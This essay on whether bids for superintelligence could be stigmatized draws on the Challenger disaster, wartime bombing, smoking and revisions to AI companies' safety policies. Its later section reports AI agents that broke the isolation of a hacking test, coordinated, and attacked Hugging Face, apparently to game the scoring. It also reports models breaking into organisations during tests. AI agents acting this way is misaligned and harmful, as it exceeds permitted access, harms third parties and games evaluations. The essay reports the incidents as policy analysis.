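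The finding's scope is uncertain. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that culture matters. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people instead miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous cells, reports that which effect occurs can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. So the rarity of bids for superintelligence might make the public quick to suspect one, or make a trained monitor overlook one.

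### How organizations get used to warnings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. The engineers ran tests, found that a ring could still seal after losing more material than that, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they did more analysis and accepted the worse damage too.

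The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one. She rejected the popular explanation that they had broken the rules and knowingly risked lives. Ingvild Bode describes a similar process in air defence, in which crews' control shrank through routine.

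On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and officials took this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the weather was too cold. Their warning was harder to defend because a series of flights had returned safely with damaged rings, and their managers overruled them.

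The disaster led NASA to redesign the joint, but a similar pattern developed elsewhere on the shuttle. Insulating foam often fell off the fuel tank during launch, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

Organizations have to reclassify some warnings because many turn out to be harmless, although people rarely write books about the harmless ones. Outsiders can ask what a decision to reclassify is based on. An engineer who has found the cause of a fault has good reason to relax about it, but if the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far, that may just be luck.

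### When people come to depend on a practice

In the early 1920s many Americans blamed motorists for the deaths of children in city streets, as the historian Peter Norton recounts in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to fit cars with devices limiting them to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motorists campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The motor industry and its allies also popularised the word "jaywalker", which moved some of the blame to pedestrians.

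Each of those deaths was a discrete event, with a date, a victim and usually a known driver. The outrage faded anyway as more families bought cars and cities grew around them. Being pervasive can therefore protect a practice from condemnation even when its harms are easy to see and attribute.

Some AI users already object when a company takes a system away. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with a new one. Users protested, and within days the company gave paying customers the old model back. Investors who have paid for data centres have a larger stake, since they expect to earn the money back from AI services. With each round of spending, more people would lose from a halt.

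### A hundred observers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether objectors persist. Suppose 100 people watch a practice that can grow more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person objects once the practice reaches their personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 1 to 100. If 40 people object at the same time, they can impose a sanction.

If the practice jumps straight to 60, 60 people object and the sanction follows. If it instead rises in steps of 10, each step crosses the limits of 10 more people. If earlier objectors give up before the next step, there are never more than 10 objectors at once, and the practice can reach 100. If everybody persists, the fourth step brings the total to 40 and triggers the sanction.

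In reality, some objectors would persist and others would give up. The table shows what happens when a fixed share of the existing objectors drops out before each new step.

| Share who keep objecting at each step | When 40 people object at once |
|---|---|
| All | Step 4, when the practice reaches 40 |
| 90 percent | Step 5, when it reaches 50 |
| 80 percent | Step 8, when it reaches 80 |
| 70 percent | Never (the total stays below 34) |
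| None | Never (the total stays at 10) |

With steps of this size, losing a tenth of the objectors each time only delays the sanction, but losing three-tenths prevents it. Gradual change can even help opponents if they all persist, because they can stop the practice at 40, whereas they could respond to the sudden jump only after it had reached 60.

The illustration assumes that people's limits stay fixed. If people instead compare each step with the last one, as participants in the penny-jar experiment seemed to do, they may never object. The illustration also leaves out dependence, which would give people another reason to stop objecting over time.

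### The bombing of cities, 1939 to 1945

On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, although Germany was already bombing Polish towns. Less than four years later, British bombers were setting whole German cities on fire. Britain had adopted this policy in steps, each with its own justification.

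| Date | What Britain did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Bombed warships but dropped only leaflets on German cities | Its promise to Roosevelt, and fear of retaliation |
| May 1940 | Began raids on oil and railway targets in the Ruhr | Germany had invaded western Europe and bombed Rotterdam |
| August 1940 | Bombed targets in Berlin | German bombs had fallen on London |
| December 1940 | Aimed a raid at the centre of Mannheim | Reprisal for raids on Coventry and other British cities |
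| February 1942 | Made the morale of German civilians, especially workers, the main target | Crews could rarely hit anything smaller than a city |
| July 1943 | Caused a firestorm in Hamburg that helped kill about 37,000 people | To destroy the city, as existing policy allowed |

The steps were small partly because bombing was inaccurate. A British report in August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have hit their target had dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Ordering crews to aim at a city instead of a factory within it could therefore make little difference to the people who lived there. The United States entered the war committed to precise attacks on industry, but its crews often used radar to bomb through cloud, and in 1945 they firebombed Tokyo.

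A few people objected throughout. George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, condemned the bombing of German cities in the House of Lords in February 1944, but he had little support. In March 1945, after the destruction of Dresden, Winston Churchill wrote in a memo that bombing "simply for the sake of increasing the terror" should be reviewed. He withdrew the memo when his air commanders protested, and sent a milder version.

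*How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber, 2018) uses the norm against bombing cities to argue that the nuclear taboo is much more fragile than most analysts think. The comparison is a useful warning, since governments also publicly supported the older norm until a war tested it. But unlike the rule against nuclear use, the rule against bombing civilians had no obvious stopping point, because it allowed attacks on military targets near them.

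Poison gas is a closer comparison, because the same European governments refrained from gassing one another in the same war. This supports Schelling's view that a limit of "none" is easier to keep to than a limit of "some". The comparison is imperfect because commanders expected much more from bombing than from gas. Gradual steps also don't fully explain the bombing. Rotterdam, Coventry and Hamburg were sudden, visible disasters, and the first two led people to demand revenge more than restraint.

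The norm later recovered. In 1977 governments agreed to a treaty that prohibits bombarding a whole town as if it were a single military target.

### Smoking, where stigma grew slowly

Smoking became stigmatized without any shocking event, even though it was once widespread. In 1965 about 42 percent of American adults smoked, including in offices, aircraft and hospitals. No single cigarette does noticeable harm, and lung cancer usually takes decades to develop. Yet by 2023 only about 11 percent of American adults smoked, and many people had come to see the habit as shameful. Smokers also lost status, and in 2007 the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, stopped hiring them.

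The stigma against smoking grew gradually, as the habit had. British and American researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, endorsed the link in 1964. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from American television and radio in 1971. Airlines had to provide no-smoking sections from 1973. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. Ireland banned it in pubs and other workplaces in 2004.

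Health officials and campaigners kept making the case against smoking for decades. Each report added to the evidence in the last, so people persuaded in 1986 joined those persuaded in 1964. Research on passive smoking in the 1980s also showed that smoking harmed bystanders too. A waiter breathing a customer's smoke could see who was responsible, even if he could never prove which cigarette had harmed him. And although smoking is a continuous habit, a rule against smoking in a particular room is all-or-nothing, so anyone can see when somebody breaks it.

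Along with stigma, higher taxes and smokers' concern for their own health contributed to this change. It also helped campaigners that most adults did not smoke and so lost nothing when an airline banned smoking. Even so, more than fifty years passed between the first strong evidence of harm and Ireland's ban, and smoking killed many millions of people in that time. A stigma against bids for superintelligence might have to form much faster.

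### Revised safety commitments at AI companies

Several AI companies have published rules about what they will do if their models become dangerous. These rules could give outsiders a fixed standard for judging each model, instead of only comparing it with the last one. But the companies write the rules themselves and can revise them as their models improve.

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of insider threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, days before releasing the first model held to that standard. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise. Under the new version, it would not pause for inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

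Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In exchange, the company promised to publish reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its safety goals. Both arguments are serious, but the one about competitors would apply equally well to almost any later weakening, because there will probably always be a competitor close behind.

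The 2025 amendment was a technical change to one standard and seems to have attracted little attention outside specialist circles. The 2026 rewrite made headlines within days, including "The end of voluntary pauses" in the newsletter Transformer. It had a date and an author, and anyone could compare the new text with the old one. Publishing a commitment can therefore turn part of a gradual process into an event. This also puts companies that make promises at a disadvantage, because only they can be accused of breaking one.

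OpenAI's rules rank a model's dangerous abilities, with "High" below "Critical". In the first version, from December 2023, the company said it would release only models that rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. A revision in April 2025 allowed it to release a "High" model if safeguards reduced the risk enough, and required safeguards at the "Critical" level even during development. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

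In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that, as a precaution, it treated as its first to reach "High" for cyberattacks. Seven months later, on 1 September, it announced that another, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach "Critical", and two days after that it began giving selected organizations access.

OpenAI defends the release by arguing that the level describes what the model could do without safeguards. The company limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. So the release did not simply break OpenAI's own rules. The threshold also had some effect in August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

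Even so, a label that sounds like a reason to stop came to mean that the model could be released with precautions. Whether this is normalization in Vaughan's sense depends on the evidence for the safeguards. If independent testers have tried hard to defeat them and failed, OpenAI has learned something about the danger. If the main evidence is that earlier releases caused no catastrophe, OpenAI is reasoning much as NASA did about the O-rings. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards, so outsiders will have to judge further steps.

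## Bids for superintelligence: which act could be condemned

Someone who thinks a company is wrong to pursue superintelligence still has to say which of its actions is wrong. Campaigners and researchers have suggested condemning the development of superintelligence itself, any training run above a set size, or AI research that no longer needs people. Critics could also condemn a company for announcing the aim, or wait until someone uses AI to do harm and condemn that use.

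*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out three conditions for a red line that help to compare these options. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and the paper concerns threats between governments, which depend on a red line that the other side understands. Nobody should be able to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, outsiders should be able to monitor whether anyone crosses it, and governments should be able to communicate it clearly. A stigma needs a line that meets much the same conditions and also lasts, because people may take decades to come to see an act as disgraceful.

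| Condemned act | Is it clear? | Can outsiders see it? | Can a developer approach it by degrees? | Will the line last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence | Only in extreme cases | Perhaps only once the system exists | Yes | Yes, though people may dispute when to lift the ban |
| Training a model above a FLOP limit | Yes | Often, with monitoring | Yes, but the limit itself is exact | Only if regulators keep lowering it |
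| Fully automated AI research | Only once people have no part in it | Hardly | Yes | Probably |
| Announcing a bid | Usually | Yes | Yes, by softening the wording | No, because developers can stop announcing it |
| Using AI to do harm | Often | Often | Less easily, if there are victims | Yes |

Harmful use does best in the table, but it fails MIRI's first condition because a company could build superintelligence without harming anyone along the way.

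### Developing superintelligence at all

In October 2025 a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon called for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories, who include five Nobel laureates, as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has 71,390 signatures, according to its web page.

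The institute says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Stigma depends on this, because people who privately object to a practice may keep quiet if they think they are alone.

It is less clear what the signatories have agreed to condemn. Their statement's definition of superintelligence covers "essentially all cognitive tasks", which leaves room for argument. A system might be better than anyone at mathematics, programming and biology, but hopeless at judging whether a witness is lying. Critics could call it superintelligence, and its developer could cite that weakness to disagree. The developer could then fix the remaining weaknesses one at a time, and by the time the system was undeniably superintelligent, it would be too late to ban its development.

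Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, offers a more precise description of what to avoid. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to AI that combines three properties at or above the level of the most capable people:

- autonomy, meaning that it acts independently
- generality, meaning that it can handle many kinds of task
- intelligence, meaning that it performs those tasks well

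Aguirre would let companies build powerful "Tool AI" as long as it did not combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. A chess program is intelligent without being general, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision has little autonomy. These three properties explain what is supposed to be dangerous better than a single scale from stupid to superintelligent does. But each property comes in degrees, so a company could still give a capable tool slightly more independence every few months. Aguirre also names eugenics among the things that people have decided not to do, although several companies now openly rank embryos by predicted intelligence.

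Condemning superintelligence itself would not take a product away from any customer, because nobody has built it yet, as with mirror bacteria. The wording also doesn't go out of date when training becomes cheaper. But the two conditions for lifting the ban could cause trouble. A developer might claim that its own safety research had met the first, and scientists would then have to argue about whether they agreed. The conditions probably made the statement easier to sign, but they also allow that building superintelligence could become acceptable, which a taboo normally rules out.

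### A limit on computation

The month after the statement, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that shows what a ban could look like. It uses the size of a training run as a proxy and would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs without approval.

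The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an advanced AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. So a small group could do some unmonitored work with legal equipment, but could break the main rule only slowly.

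The upper limit is low by current standards. The treaty's drafters estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. The drafters chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

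A numerical compute limit works well in law because anyone with accurate records can tell whether a developer has exceeded it. It is harder to imagine the public being horrified by a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP when one of 0.9 × 10²⁴ is legal. But the alcohol limit for drivers is just as arbitrary, and drink-driving is widely considered shameful, probably because people know the harm drunk drivers cause. Exceeding a FLOP limit might become stigmatized if people came to associate large training runs with a danger they could picture.

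The limit would also become less effective over time, because developers keep finding better methods and data and so need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. The table shows how much of the original computation would still be needed if the requirement fell threefold or sixfold every year.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
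|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 |
| Sixfold | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/216 |

If governments left the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for three years, then at the threefold rate a developer could legally train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. At the sixfold rate, it could train one that would take 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in the first case and 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in the second.

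The second figure is below the level at which the treaty requires any monitoring. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and efficiency gains would close that gap in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half at the sixfold rate. After that, a developer could match a model at today's upper limit without telling anyone.

These rates are very uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Their plausible range was five to fourteen months, which over three years means a fall of between about sixfold and 150-fold. They measured performance by how well models predict text, and the computation needed for dangerous abilities might fall at a different rate.

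The decay might be faster than such estimates suggest, because developers can improve a model after its main training run. MIRI notes that even developers do not fully foresee how much ability this can add. The decay might also be slower, since some improvements may help only very large models, which the treaty would forbid. The drafters hope to slow it further by restricting research on better training methods. Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can think of better methods without a data centre.

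In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. The limit would fall as training methods improved. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued for a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

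Lowering the ceiling would keep the law useful but make the line harder to stigmatize. Part of the appeal of "no nuclear tests" is that the permitted number is always zero. Under Yudkowsky's ceiling, a company could train the same model every year and break the law in the fourth year because the ceiling had dropped. People can learn to obey a changing rule, as they do with tax law, but few attach moral feeling to a particular year's tax thresholds.

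Aguirre would also limit the computation used to run finished models. This addresses a gap in a training limit, since a developer could run a permitted model faster or in many more copies. But a cap on running models would affect ordinary customers much more directly, giving them a reason to oppose it.

### AI research without people

Another option is to condemn a particular way of building superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own, with each generation developing the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this the most plausible path to AI dominance, because a country that automated its research might leap ahead of rivals that had been only months behind. They also think it is a plausible way to lose control of AI, since people would have little part in designing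 the resulting systems.

They define a recursion as "fully autonomous" research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. At one extreme, a scientist asks a chatbot to fix a program. At the other, thousands of AI systems design, train and test their successors while the staff wait for the results.

Most real cases will be somewhere in between. MIRI predicts "salami slicing", in which a developer takes steps so small that none clearly crosses the line. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies said that people remained in charge.

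Suppose AI does 95 percent of the research at some company, and a manager approves a one-page plan every Monday. The company hasn't crossed a line drawn at fully autonomous research, but the manager may have no more real control than an officer with a few seconds to veto a missile launch. Campaigners would then need a standard for meaningful human control over research, and diplomats have not agreed on one for weapons after more than a decade of trying.

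Drawing the line earlier might not help. MIRI points out that AI abilities tend to advance together, so a company that builds a better programming assistant also builds a better AI researcher, whether or not it means to. A line that prohibited the researcher would also prohibit the assistant, which many customers value. MIRI therefore prefers a much earlier line that is easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

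Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nobody would need a finer definition to recognize a clear case, such as a rival using a huge fleet of AI systems to build the next generation without people. They add that in most projections, such a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so others would have time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the US power grid. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. But they accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

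Vagueness is easier to defend in a threat than in a stigma. A government that makes a threat can decide for itself whether a rival has gone too far. A court can likewise decide what counts as "reasonable", and its decision binds everyone involved. Stigma has no judge, so it works only if many observers reach the same conclusion on their own. Vagueness probably makes that much less likely, especially when some observers own shares in the company they are judging.

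Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But views on nuclear weapons changed after the United States had used them to destroy two cities. People may have to form a view of superintelligence before they see what it can do.

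### Announcing the aim

An announced bid is the easiest to attribute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, presented a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

Companies use the word "superintelligence" because it attracts investors and ambitious researchers. In September 2026, President Trump used it in the name of an agreement on self-regulation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. If the word became shameful, companies would choose another, as geneticists did when they dropped "eugenics".

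A stigma on announcing a bid for superintelligence might still have some effect, because a company that could not name its goal would find it harder to raise billions of dollars or recruit people who want to be part of something historic. But it would penalize honest developers first, and a secret government project would escape it.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the calls to slow down

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether people respond more strongly to a discrete incident than to steady progress. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been taking a hacking test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700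 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack had a specific date, a victim and a probable culprit, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it, so critics had to blame the company for failing to prevent it.

In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, though by then it was also worried about its next model's hacking abilities. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation.

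AI systems were also improving quickly that year. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score on the version designed for fair comparison rose from about 0.5 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September. Anthropic's figures on automated research rose over roughly the same period. The press covered these results, but there is little sign that anyone investigated or punished a company over them.

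The contrast is consistent with the claim that condemnation requires a discrete event, but it could also have a simpler explanation, that breaking into another company's computers is wrong and scoring well on a puzzle isn't. A fairer test would compare sudden and gradual versions of the same harm, but the events of 2026 don't allow that comparison.

Even after the attack, OpenAI does not seem to have lost much standing with investors. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In November, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*, Anthropic reported spectacular growth in its stock-market documents and acknowledged extreme risks from AI.

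September's calls to slow AI development are evidence to the contrary. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He also wrote that AI was starting to improve itself "across the industry", which is a gradual process. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

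Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this but said that the situation was urgent and needed practical solutions. These responses suggest that people can object to more than discrete events. Leading developers seem to have looked at where a trend was going and said publicly that it was moving too fast.

The calls came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, however, so the incident may have prompted some of them. They also fell far short of stigma, since Amodei and Altman did not describe the work as shameful and both companies kept releasing models. A collective slowdown may also suit whoever is ahead. Other executives disagreed openly and apparently without embarrassment. In November, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* still described a divided industry, in which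 the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

Diplomats have also found it easier to condemn uses of AI than its development. At a summit in Barbados that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a ban on autonomous weapons. But he said that protecting people from AI's risks was not meant "to stop innovation or spread fear", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

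In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". This is reasonable if the next incident could be much worse. But the phrase also shows how useful incidents are to campaigners, who can point to one more easily than to a trend on a graph.

Street protests have been small so far. HeadTopics reports that about a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices one Saturday in November, and that the organisers announced rallies in some twenty cities. They wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence.

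### Whether stigma has to come before law

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued since 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI development more effectively than regulation. In his view, AI researchers are especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to high status. If the public came to see their work as evil, many could move to other well-paid computing jobs, and investors could invest elsewhere. He expects public anger to start with things people already dislike, such as unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence.

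Miller also thinks laws depend on stigma. A ban on superintelligence would eventually require police and officials to act against rich and determined people, and he doubts they would do so unless they believed the ban was morally right. He cites slavery and landmines as cases where formal rules and moral condemnation worked together.

Critics of this strategy worry that it could backfire. If a small group calls AI developers evil before most people agree, the public may see the accusers as the strange ones. Many people also rely on AI scientists to tell them whether the danger is real, so a campaign that insults those scientists could lose the people best able to confirm it. Miller replies that most people are already worried and don't realise how many others agree. A poll cited by Roussel and colleagues gives him some support, with 64 percent of Americans saying nobody should develop superintelligence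 until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But telling a pollster this is much easier than refusing to work for an AI company or use its products.

Miller's kind of stigma would attach to a profession instead of an act, so it would not require a precise definition of a bid for superintelligence. But it would also punish people who had nothing to do with a bid. After COVID-19, suspicion of virus research spread to an engineer working on arthritic joints. Anger about sexual chatbots or lost jobs could likewise be directed at a hospital's diagnostic software, while a laboratory that sold nothing to the public went unnoticed.

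By contrast, a court could enforce Yudkowsky's legal ceiling before most people felt strongly about it, and the moral feeling might follow, as it did to some extent with smoking in restaurants. Someone would still have to pass the law first, and the political will for that does not yet exist, as the draft treaty acknowledges.

AI is hard to stigmatize partly because governments see it as an achievement. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, including reputational costs, and judges AI the harder case on all of them. The comparison rests on judgment rather than measurement, but AI's prestige is clear enough. Rendall and colleagues add that a rival's work on AI looks "ostensibly harmless", and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it.

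Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium could nevertheless be in a country's own interest. They model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Most critics of a moratorium assume that racing is always the better choice, because a country that pauses alone may lose. Roussel and colleagues point out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the winner too. Depending on how bad that would be and how far one country leads, their model has four possible outcomes:

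- Both countries race.
- Both pause.
- Each wants to pause, but only if the other does.
- The leader pauses and the country behind it races.

In a simpler example, two equally advanced countries value winning safely at 1 and losing safely at 0. Each country that races has a separate 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, which both value at −*C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 2.3.

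If the rival is already racing, a country that pauses has an expected payoff of −0.15*C*. If it races too, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent, and the country's expected payoff is about 0.36 − 0.28*C*. Pausing is therefore better when *C* exceeds about 2.8.

| Cost of disaster, compared with the value of winning | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below 2.3 times | Race, whatever the rival does |
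| 2.3 to 2.8 times | Do whatever the rival does |
| Above 2.8 times | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If the risk of disaster is 15 percent, pausing alongside a rival that has paused makes sense when a disaster would be at least 2.8 times as bad as winning would be good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would consider that a low threshold. But leaders act on the risk they believe in, and if they put it at 1 percent, the disaster would have to be at least 49 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants the moratorium.

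Stigma would change the calculation by penalizing countries that race. Suppose a racing country lost allies and reputation worth a tenth of the value of winning. In the same example, each country would then pause, whatever the other did, if the harm from a disaster were about 2.0 times the value of winning, down from about 2.8. But other countries could impose that penalty only if they agreed that the country was racing. A government that called its project a national cloud computing service and kept its training runs just under the limit might never face it.
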